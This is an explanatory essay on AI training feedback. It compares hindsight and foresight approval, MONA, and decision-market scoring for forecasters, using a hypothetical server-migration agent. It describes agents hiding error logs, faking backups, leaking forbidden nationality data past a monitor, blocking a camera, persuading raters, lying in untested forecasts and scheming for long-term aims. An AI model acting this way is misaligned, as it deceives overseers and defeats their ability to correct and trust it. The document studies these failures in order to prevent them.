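Waiting for real outcomes makes training slow, and some of those outcomes would hurt people, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating them. They accept that the simulator will make mistakes, but argue that the system has no incentive to cause those mistakes if the simulator never reads what the system told the user. For example, a false claim about a television can persuade the shopper without affecting the simulated television.

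The last row of the first table supports this. Llama-2-7B simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, yet training on its simulations raised true utility from −0.71 to 0.12.

This independence stops the system from creating errors in the simulator, but not from benefiting from errors that are already there. If the simulator always underestimates the harm from missing logs, training will favour plans that lose logs, even though nobody has misled the simulator. Choosing among many plans makes this worse, because the plan that looks best is likely to be one that the simulator overrates, just as the best of several training runs looks better than it is. (Real outcomes can mislead training too, because a system may learn to get good results in ways the rater wouldn't accept.)

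It is also harder to keep the simulation independent of the agent outside a shop. The features of each television came from a list that existed before the conversation. To simulate the server migration, a model would need facts about which services are running and what is in the logs, and it would probably get them from the agent. If the agent leaves out the program that records scheduled jobs, the simulation will show the firm passing its audit in two years. Hiding the agent's sales pitch from the simulator wouldn't prevent this.

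The argument fails if the simulator is itself deceptive. Liang and colleagues say that their method can use capable world models that may not be aligned with human aims. But their test with the assistant's own model varied the simulator's accuracy and gave it no reason to favour any plan. A deceptive system acting as the simulator could work out, without reading the conversation, that forecasting good outcomes would help another copy of itself.

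Suppose an honest estimate again puts the risk of disaster from the server agent's proposal at 20%, above the 9% line for approval. Training on accurate simulations would discourage the proposal, but if a deceptive simulator produces disasters in only 5% of its runs, training would encourage the proposal instead. The rater may also be more confident than before, because they seem to have seen the results. A good record of short-term predictions wouldn't rule out such a simulator, just as it doesn't rule out a patient deceiver.

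### What hindsight leaves out

Even an honest simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that when a rater sees N steps of consequences, the measured difference in value between two ways of behaving is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. Without the first factor, this is the largest difference in value there could be, so γ^(N+1) is the share of that maximum that the rater might miss. With weekly steps and γ = 0.99, four weeks of hindsight could miss up to 95% of it, and two years could miss up to 35%. These are worst cases, but they show why a successful restore test says little about a plan whose main effects come later.

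Raters also see only the consequences of the choice they made. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained on hindsight feedback said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so they had no way of knowing that the true utility was 0.81 instead of 1. The server firm has the same difficulty comparing the new backup software with the old.

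Finally, people may not recognise a bad outcome when it happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

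In one group of about 50 cases, users sent personal messages the assistant had written, and often regretted it at once. In another group of about the same size, users acted on conspiracy theories and other false beliefs the assistant had endorsed. Some lost money or damaged relationships, yet most still held the beliefs. The researchers could see regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so some may have changed their minds later. But a user who blames the bad outcome on the conspiracy would probably still rate the assistant well in hindsight.

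### Raters who see only part of what happened

Research on this problem began with raters who were missing facts about the present. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and has to guess what actually happened. If G(s) is the true value of a sequence of events s, the rater's score is

Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to each sequence after seeing o. Training on these scores favours whatever looks best to the rater.

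One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can discard the error messages. Similarly, the server agent might run a restore test that succeeds half the time. The rater values a success at +10, a visible failure at −10, and no test at 0. A hidden failure is worth −20, because nobody will fix the backups. If the agent shows every result, its average score is 0. If it discards error messages, a failure leaves the log blank. A rater who thinks a blank log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure and a 90% chance of meaning that no test was run scores it at −2. The agent's average score then rises to 4, while the true average falls to −5. Hiding errors raises the agent's score unless the rater thinks that at least half of blank logs hide a failure.

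Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the rater overestimates the system's performance more than before and the system's score rises. If the rater is too suspicious, the result can be overjustification, in which the system wastes effort proving that it did well. It might, for example, fill the log with details the rater would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues prove that if the events fully determine the observation, a system that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a system that is best but doesn't look it.

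In principle, developers who knew exactly what the rater believed could correct for those beliefs. In four small tests, this correction led to the best action three times. But Lang and colleagues also show that some feedback fits several sets of human preferences, in which case even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs can't identify the right one. They leave out systems that report their own results, such as the server agent or an investment manager that falsely says the client's assets are growing.

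In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human raters three minutes to check a model's answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a computer program it wrote. Training the model with RLHF raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. With one reward model, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers about stories before training and 65% after. They accepted 30% of wrong programs before training and 48% after. Some of those programs passed every test the raters wrote, and raters spent slightly longer checking programs after the model was trained.

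There is good reason to doubt how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model for the story task never saw the story. The model answering the questions saw so little of the story that it could not reliably answer 86–88% of them. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full story, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other help.

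When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that it taught the model to mislead. When they withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the study with human raters. They also repaired only one of the three experiments, so the programming result might still hold, although the setup also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

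The shopping experiment doesn't have this flaw. The assistant could read the product list, and hindsight feedback taught the same model to use it honestly. But anyone rating a two-year forecast today has much the same problem as a reward model that hasn't seen the story. They can reward a convincing argument but can't tell whether it is correct.

### Persuasion and tired reviewers

Training on ratings can work this way only if a system's words can change what people expect. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using quizzes that mixed trivia, illusions and forecasts. They paid quiz takers for correct answers, and paid human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were arguing for. On some questions, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer.

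People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Deceptive human persuaders lowered this to 62.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, lowered it to 55.1%. When arguing for the right answer, human persuaders raised accuracy to 78.0% and Claude raised it to 82.4%. These figures combine all three kinds of question, so they don't show whether forecasts were easier to shift than facts. Claude's advantage seemed to come partly from using words that express total certainty, such as "completely".

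The quiz takers became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question. After Claude had argued for an answer they were confident was wrong, quiz takers followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. An overseer could become sceptical in the same way after catching a false immediate forecast, but a system that lied only about the long run would give the overseer few chances to catch it.

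*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. These approvals are foresight feedback, since the overseer gives them before the action runs. If developers train on them as signs of success, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. Nobody has yet shown this whole cycle in an experiment, but each step is plausible.

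Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The server overseer could estimate the risk of losing the audit trail before reading the proposal, which would leave a record of how far the agent's arguments moved the estimate. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. A company can easily plant a false list of running services, but it can't plant a known error in most two-year forecasts because it doesn't know the right answer.

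## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Hindsight feedback removes the reward for overselling a plan, but it creates a reward for making the results look better than they are. If the server agent's score depends on how clean the logs look after a month, the agent can raise it by keeping the servers healthy or by installing logging software that misses faults. A rater who sees only the logs can't tell which the agent did.

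MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by never letting later results affect the score. Its optimisation is myopic because training credits each action only with what it earns at its own step. The overseer provides the non-myopic approval by forecasting how useful the action will be later and adding that forecast to the score.

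MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well although the designers wouldn't want it, and the multi-step kind needs at least two actions that raise the score only in combination. For example, an agent might install leaky logging software and later fake a backup. MONA does nothing to stop single-step hacking, such as misleading a rater in one answer.

### The objective

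Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an agent in state s_i towards the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + average of Σ γ^(j−i) × r(s_j, a_j), summed over all later steps j

where r is the reward for a step and γ discounts later rewards. MONA drops the sum and puts the overseer's approval, A, in its place:

r(s_i, a_i) + A(s_i, a_i)

Suppose the server agent first installs logging software and then makes a backup. The first-step scores below already include the overseer's forecast. Faking the backup scores 1.0 if the logs don't show it and 0 if they do. A real backup scores 0.6 because it is slow.

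| First step | Score | Best second step | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install complete logs | 0.9 | Make a real backup | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Install patchy logs | 0.8 | Fake the backup | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training compares the totals, so it teaches the agent to install patchy logs and fake the backup. MONA compares 0.9 with 0.8, so it teaches the agent to install complete logs. Once those are installed, a real backup scores best.

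Even if the overseer didn't realise that patchy logs make faking possible, and scored patchy and complete logs both at 0.9, MONA wouldn't train the agent to prefer the patchy ones. The agent might still pick them by chance.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a method between MONA and ordinary training. It credits an action with the rewards from M steps, starting with the step in which the action is taken, and adds the overseer's approval to cover what comes afterwards. M, the optimisation horizon, is 1 in MONA and the length of the task in ordinary training. In the example, raising M from 1 to 2 is enough to bring back the fake backup.

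Rewards beyond the horizon have no direct effect on what the agent learns, whereas a discount factor only reduces their weight. Rewards beyond the horizon can still have an indirect effect when M is more than 1. Training on later rewards changes how the agent will act at later steps, which changes the reward that follows from the present action within its M steps.

### What the agent still has a reason to control

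Farquhar and colleagues prove their main theorem with the causal diagrams described earlier, in which an agent has a control incentive on anything along a path of arrows from its action to a reward that counts. For an ordinary agent, arrows run from the action to the state it produces and then from each state to the next. Every state leads to a reward that counts, so the agent has a control incentive on all the states. For a MONA agent, only the current step's reward and the approval count, so it has a control incentive on those two and on the state that directly determines them, but on nothing later.

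The agent has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so it still has reason to distort their forecast. If the server agent can persuade the overseer that patchy logs are worth another 0.2, the score for patchy logs rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and MONA trains the agent to install them.

MONA may even make the forecast a better target. If a developer who had weighted the overseer's forecast and real results equally switches to MONA, the weight on the forecast doubles, so the same distortion moves the score twice as far. The overseer is then worse off in this respect unless judging one step at a time makes the forecast sufficiently harder to distort.

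The theorem also depends on where the approval comes from. If the overseer waits to see what happens before approving, an arrow runs from the later states to the approval, and the agent again has a reason to control those states.

An earlier proposal, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), tried to protect the feedback itself from agents that can influence every source of it. The agent carries out one action while the overseer rates another, independently chosen action for the same situation, so an action that corrupts the feedback can't systematically raise its own rating. Uesato and colleagues show that this gives the agent the right incentives for a certain class of corruption. Farquhar and colleagues see MONA as similar in spirit, with weaker assumptions.

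### Writing tests and deciding loans

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the first two, both agents received the same scores for the same behaviour. The only difference was whether training credited the first step with the reward from the second.

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, to solve short programming problems. The agent wrote ten tests for a problem, and another copy of the model scored them on validity and correctness but not on how well they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers kept separate tests to measure how good the programs really were. Because the model was already good at such problems, they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement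 in training.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on the separate tests, where the MONA agent did better despite earning less measured reward. The MONA agent also tried easy tests during training, but never got credit at the test-writing step for the programs that passed them.

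In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The summary had to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it. The researchers had invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent scored 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

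The ordinary agent scored close to 1, and the monitor almost never penalised it. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply, so its summaries must have passed on the forbidden information. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

The monitor was no better at catching leaks in one case than in the other. MONA worked because it gave the agent no reason to leak. But the researchers chose two-step tasks in which cheating would be easy to recognise, so the results don't show how often ordinary training leads to cheating elsewhere.

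### A blocked camera and a longer horizon

The third experiment allowed much longer plans. An agent has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole on a 4×4 grid that contains two boxes. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent should earn only one point. But if the agent first pushes one box in front of the camera, it can then get both into the hole. The designers' own measure subtracts a point for the second box, which cancels the point for the first.

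Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a calculation of how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position. With a horizon of one step, the trained agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. With longer horizons, it increasingly learned to block the camera.

They then added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without cheating at some horizons. With no approval at all, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task but was less prone to cheat than with very noisy approval, so a bad forecast can lead to more cheating than no forecast.

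The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the cheat takes. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, cheating appeared only at longer horizons. A company training a server agent wouldn't know how long the shortest cheat was, so it would have to set the horizon cautiously.

A shorter horizon isn't always safer. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91. An agent can also take the first step of a long cheat because that step earns a high reward by itself, which can bring it close enough to find the rest. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for long cheats, but it means they can't prove that a given horizon rules out cheats above a given length.

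The approval in this experiment came from an ideal calculation that no real overseer could perform. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with a learned approver. Two simple models estimated from examples how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. The first two rows below come from data released by the original researchers, and the third is Heath's best run with a learned approver.

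| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence in both directions. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may have needed more practice. It also failed at the task most of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that can't do anything has no chance to cheat. Most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent could learn the intended behaviour or start blocking the camera.

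### Six ways to build the approval

MONA's protection depends on the approval being a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The server examples assume the agent has proposed new logging software.

| | Source of the approval | In the server example | Cheating it can reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The administrator asks whether the software would help them complete the migration | A step that wrongly looks helpful to them |
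| 2 | The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | The administrator asks whether it would help the agent complete the migration | A step that looks useful because of what the agent seems likely to do next |
| 3 | A stronger predictor makes the forecast | An auditing firm or a prediction market estimates the result | A cheat that the predictor foresees but doesn't mention |
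| 4 | The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The administrator completes the migration on a test copy of the servers | A cheat that the administrator completes unknowingly |
| 5 | The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The agent completes it on the test copy | Any cheat that works on the test copy |
| 6 | The agent finishes the task for real | The agent completes it on the live servers | Any cheat that works |

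Methods later in the list are less safe because approval depends less on what the overseer understands and more on what happens. Under the first two methods, a step gets approval only if the overseer can see a reason for it, while under the last two it can get approval for reasons that nobody has noticed. Later methods also give the agent more freedom. The first method rules out any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. Judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, so Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice more often.

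The third method is less safe than it may look. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality. They would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning the reason for their prediction.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the risk in the fourth. They gave each loan summary to a separate model that received no further training, had that model make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to pass the nationality to that model. Having someone else finish the task stops the agent from coordinating with its own later steps, but the agent still has a reason to steer whoever takes over.

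In the fifth method, the agent can't gain from anything the simulation leaves out, which prevents a few kinds of cheating. For example, a test copy of the servers without real users would give it no practice in misleading users. The sixth method is effectively the same as ordinary training.

A developer could also move down the list without noticing, for example by training a model to predict approval from records of which past actions turned out well. The model's forecasts would then depend on outcomes, including any that past agents had falsified. In their post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval worked backwards from outcomes for this reason. Heath's learned approver comes close to that kind of approval, which is another reason to want a longer run.

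Apart from the loan test, the only support for the ordering is argument, and the paper leaves it to others to measure how quickly safety falls in realistic tasks.

### Foresight or hindsight

The case for MONA seems to contradict the finding that hindsight feedback, in the form of training on simulated outcomes, made shopping assistants far more honest. Farquhar and colleagues describe that work as a remedy for sycophancy, a single-step problem, and argue that hindsight feedback allows multi-step cheating. For future systems more capable than people, they consider it safer to keep foresight feedback and use other methods to stop single-step deception.

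The two methods protect against different lies. In the earlier approval example, a harmless change was worth +10 to the overseer and a disaster −100, so a change with a 20% risk of disaster was worth −12 on average. Suppose an agent seeks approval for such a change, and accurate logs would show any disaster before the rating.

| What the agent does | Foresight rating | Average hindsight rating | True average |
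|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades the rater that the risk is 8% | +1.2 | −12 | −12 |
| Admits the 20% risk, but hides disasters from the logs | −12 | +10 | −12 |

Foresight feedback rewards the first agent and hindsight feedback rewards the second. An agent that used both methods would get a good rating under either kind of feedback.

Neither side's experiments test the other side's main concern. The shopping assistants could mislead a customer but couldn't falsify the outcome, because they couldn't change the television or the product list. The agents in the MONA experiments could interfere with later evaluation, but approval came from fixed models and formulas, not from a person they were trying to persuade over many conversations.

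Hindsight works better when results arrive soon, the rater can recognise a failure, and the agent can't write to the instrument that measures it. A nightly backup meets these conditions if someone outside the agent's control runs the restore test. Foresight works better when the agent can reach the instrument, when a bad action would do damage before anyone could rate it, or when the main results come long after the rating. For the two-year audit forecast, real hindsight isn't available in time, and simulated hindsight would be only as accurate as the facts it uses.

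An overseer can also combine hindsight and foresight. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, suggested letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action before rating it. This would catch simple mistakes, such as clicking the wrong link, without rewarding plans whose benefits come many steps later. With the server agent, the overseer would see which services stopped and predict everything after that. The combination is safe only if the immediate result comes from the machine itself and no single action can do irreversible harm.

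### The loss of performance

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would have given it a low rating, so MONA would have taught the program to avoid it.

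In Go, a baffling move that wins is a good move, because the rules for winning are exact. For most work the reward is only an approximation, so a baffling plan that scores well may be either brilliant or a cheat. Farquhar and colleagues accept losing the brilliant plans to avoid the cheats. MONA will almost always score worse on the measure used in training, because ordinary training maximises that measure and MONA doesn't. In the programming experiment, only the separate tests showed that the MONA agent was better.

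They also prove two results about how good a MONA agent can be. If the approval for each action equals the reward the best possible agent would go on to earn, MONA finds the best possible behaviour. If it equals the reward some expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. For example, if an expert habitually chooses an option worth 5 when another is worth 7, an agent that copied the expert would also choose the option worth 5, but MONA would choose the one worth 7. Both results require accurate approval, but an overseer who could accurately judge consequences over two years would already have solved most of the problem.

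In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of that time. They judged that developers could still find and fix most reward hacking, and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade the monitor.

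When a commenter asked why companies hadn't adopted MONA if it worked, Shah replied that it usually lowers measured reward and that little serious reward hacking was occurring at the time. But a company that waits until it sees serious multi-step cheating will have no experience building good approval, so its first attempt will probably perform badly. It may also never see the cheating, though it could still notice a benefit by comparing results it didn't train on, such as how often each agent's code causes faults months later.

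### Deception in a single step

A MONA agent still has a reason to make each step look as good as possible. In the programming experiment, it sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Separating the two steps did not prevent this, but the penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do it. Letting the agent explain its proposals gives the overseer more information, but it also gives the agent more opportunities to mislead.

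Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step cheating is easier to catch and usually does less harm. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation, and it starts from a situation the overseer can still understand, whereas a long plan can first move the system into circumstances nobody has seen. Developers can also choose the step size, and should make each step too small to do unacceptable damage.

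That last condition may be hard to meet. In the PocketOS deletion, a single command did the damage, so limiting the agent to one command at a time wouldn't have made the step small enough. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the safe step for very capable systems might have to be very short, and nobody knows how short.

The commenter who asked why companies hadn't adopted MONA also worried that long training would produce actions that impress the judges and accomplish nothing. Shah answered that an overseer who sees the history can correct many mistakes at the next step. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, the agent will land on the menu page, and the overseer can then approve going back. That works for errors that become visible, but not for the program omitted from the server agent's list of services, because every later step would look normal until the audit.

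### Short-sighted training and far-sighted thinking

An agent trained one step at a time may still plan further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues take this concern mainly from Richard Ngo's *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020). An agent might reason about its own long-term goals while choosing an action, and pick one that commits its later selves to those goals. MONA wouldn't reward this, but whatever makes the agent good at its work might also incline it to plan ahead, and its goals might not match what training rewarded.

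Farquhar and colleagues accept that this concern is reasonable and don't claim to guarantee against it. MONA removes one cause of long-term scheming, which is rewarding an agent for the later results of its plans. An agent that already has long-term aims could still earn approval until it can act on them. The tests in the previous sections, despite their weaknesses, would still be the main evidence about such an agent.

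A second objection is that approval and reward can carry the same information. Let A be the overseer's whole score for an action, and define a new reward as

A(s, a) − γ × (the highest A available in the next state)

When an ordinary agent adds up these rewards over a task, each subtraction cancels against the best available score at the next step, so the total is the score for the first action minus a loss for every later action that falls short of the best available. The agent therefore does best by taking the highest-scoring action at every step, as a MONA agent would. If an overseer could supply perfect approval, developers could use it to train a far-sighted agent that behaves the same way.

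The usual reply is that real feedback has errors, and that errors in approval do less harm than errors in reward. For example, a far-sighted agent rewarded for collecting berries has a reason to seize land and disable anyone who might interfere. If the agent is trained on approval instead, a person judges each step and can refuse the first one that looks like a seizure of power, even if it would produce more berries.

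This reply assumes that the overseer judges the step itself. An overseer who approves whatever seems likely to produce the most berries will also approve acquiring resources, since resources help. The separate approvals aren't independent safeguards, because they all rely on the same forecast. In the server example, an overseer who asked only whether a proposal would speed up the migration could approve wider permissions for the agent every week. The overseer has to include the loss of control in the forecast, so the approach again depends on the long-run forecast.

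### Pressure to lengthen the horizon

Even a developer who starts with short horizons may have reasons to extend them. Suppose a company trains an agent to write software. It could have reviewers judge the code by reading it, as in MONA, or run the code and measure how users respond in the first hour. Running it gives much better information, so a company that relies on reviewers may fall behind one that runs the code.

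But training on the first hour also rewards agents that hide error reports or interfere with the measurements during that hour. The company may discover this weeks later, when customers complain directly or stop coming back. The obvious fix is to mark those cases as failures and train on them. The agent may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that take more than a few weeks to discover. In the second case, the company has unintentionally extended the optimisation horizon from an hour to weeks.

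Selection can have the same effect even if no agent learns anything new. In a pool of 100 candidate agents, 95 might tamper for short-term gain, while 5 behave well for now because they have long-term aims. If later discoveries eliminate 90% of the first group and none of the second, 14 or 15 agents remain, and the share with long-term aims rises from 5% to about 34%. Each round of repairs makes the record look better but leaves agents that are harder to judge.

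Late results also help an agent learn to plan, which gives companies a simpler reason to wait for them. A developer can give a provisional reward immediately and revise it as results come in. Each revision makes the agent more useful and moves its training further from MONA.

One counterargument is that tampering hurts the company that uses the agent. Firms already spend money to prevent false accounts and dishonest employees, and an agent would have to hide its tampering extremely well to avoid alarming anyone. This is good reason to expect companies to react, but less reason to expect them to react well, because retraining on the discovered cases is cheap and makes the visible problem disappear. A more thorough repair costs more and may show no immediate benefit, so a competitor can gain by skipping it.

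The pressure would ease if developers could get long-run forecasts from agents trained only on short horizons. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes doing this with a chain of short forecasts. The system predicts what it will predict at the next step and is rewarded based on how close it comes. Only the last forecast in the chain is scored against the real outcome.

Suppose the server agent forecasts the risk of a failed audit every month for two years, and the honest figure stays at 20% until the result arrives. Each forecast is scored against the next one, and the last is scored against the result. An agent that cares only about its next reward does best to report 20% in the final month. A month earlier, it should expect to report 20% next, so it should report 20% then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An agent with longer-term aims could instead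 report 5% every month. Each report would match the next, so it would receive no penalty until the result, when the lie would add an average penalty of 0.15² ≈ 0.02. This scoring therefore gives honest long-run forecasts only if the agent is as short-sighted as its training.

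## Forecasters with no stake in the decision

An overseer can also try to remove the forecaster's reason to lie. In the leverage model, a forecaster that gained nothing from approval would behave as if δ were zero for every forecast, including the two-year one. The overseer could therefore replace the server agent's forecasts with those of a separate system rewarded only for accuracy.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy gives them a stake in the decision, because their forecasts help determine which action the overseer takes, and some actions have more predictable outcomes than others.

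### How an accurate forecaster can sink the better option

Suppose the backups are failing, and the overseer can either patch the old software or replace it. Patching has a 40% chance of failure and replacing has a 90% chance. The overseer picks the option with the lower forecast risk, and the forecaster's penalty is the squared error of its forecast for that option.

| Forecaster | Forecast for patching | Forecast for replacing | Overseer's choice | True risk | Average penalty |
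|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 90% | Patch | 40% | 0.24 |
| Dishonest | 95% | 90% | Replace | 90% | 0.09 |

The dishonest forecaster steers the overseer towards replacing the software, which will almost certainly fail. Its forecast for that option is exactly right, and it scores better because near-certain failure is easy to predict. Nobody finds out that its forecast for patching is badly wrong, because nobody applies the patch.

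A forecast about a rejected action is never tested, so its horizon does not matter. A false immediate forecast would normally be exposed within a minute, but if it gets the action rejected, it is as safe for the deceiver as a false two-year forecast. If the overseer penalises squared error at a rate of s but takes the action only with probability π, the forecast's distortability rises from 1/(2s) to 1/(2sπ), which grows without limit as π approaches zero. A server agent that wanted its new software approved could describe that software accurately and exaggerate the dangers of the patch.

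Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), they proved that if the overseer consults one forecaster and always takes the action with the best forecast, the problem affects every scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike.

Markets have the same weakness. In a decision market, traders forecast what would happen under each possible action, the decision-maker picks the most promising action, and only the forecasts for that action are scored. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. Traders earn points for improving on the previous forecast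 for the chosen option. If this trader is honest, the company picks wind, and the trader earns nothing because they did not change the wind forecast. By claiming that wind is hopeless, the trader can get the company to pick solar and expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

### Occasionally choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can restore honesty by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing each action's score by that chance. Suppose the overseer takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. Any penalty on the less favoured option is then multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets its rarity. The forecaster therefore faces the full average penalty on both forecasts, whichever option the overseer prefers. Honest forecasts carry an average penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting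 a 95% risk for the patch would add 0.55² ≈ 0.30 to that penalty without benefiting the forecaster.

They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know won't be marked. They will prepare evenly only if every question has some chance of being marked and the assistant gives more weight to the ones less likely to be chosen.

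Every scoring rule for a decision market needs this randomness, and with a single forecaster the exceptions are too rare to be much use. The overseer therefore has to take some actions that look bad. In the backup example, this raises the average failure rate only from 40% to 42.5%. But with the earlier values of +10 for a harmless change and −100 for a disaster, an action with a 90% chance of disaster has an expected value of −89, so even a 5% chance of taking it lowers the expected value of each decision by about 4.5.

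The overseer could lower the chance to 0.1%, but the forecaster would then face a test only about once in 1,000 decisions, with a penalty 1,000 times the normal size. Hudson notes that training with very small probabilities requires very large amounts of data. The overseer must also commit to following the rule even when the evidence favours breaking it. An administrator who has just read a credible warning of disaster would have to press Approve if the random draw required it. If the forecaster expects the administrator to refuse, it can lie safely again.

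There is some evidence that learning systems can use such scores. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used these scores to train simulated agents, each holding part of the information needed for a decision, to report that information.

An easier alternative is to score forecasts against a substitute result that arrives before the decision, one of several remedies that *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists. For example, the overseer could try both the patch and the replacement on a test copy of the servers, then score both immediate forecasts without having to take a bad action on the live machines.

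### Paying for good advice

The overseer could instead ask for a recommendation and give the adviser a share of the results. An adviser who receives 1% of a project's profit wants the most profitable option, so the overseer can always follow the advice. Chen and colleagues show that this works for anyone who wants the highest average value.

However, the overseer learns less this way. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, proves that a payment rule that encourages good recommendations can also reward an honest estimate of the recommended action's average value, but no other detail about its outcome. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would make predictable actions more attractive to the adviser. Under the earlier values, a change with a 5% risk of disaster is worth 4.5 on average, and the adviser would have no incentive to distinguish it from a change that is certain to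 be worth 4.5.

The permitted rules all amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. If the overseer offers shares at steadily rising prices, the adviser buys until the price exceeds their estimate of a share's expected value, which reveals that estimate. With several advisers, nobody should be able to bet against the project, because anyone who did would profit from bad advice.

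Giving an AI agent a share in the results is a form of hindsight feedback, so it also rewards the agent for falsifying the logs. It requires the overseer to put a number on the outcome, which is difficult when the outcome is whether the overseer can still audit the agent.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson avoids random choice by scoring forecasters against their rivals, much as Barreras and Riascos do. Each forecaster gets its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. These scores add up to zero, so an action that is easier to predict gives no forecaster an advantage.

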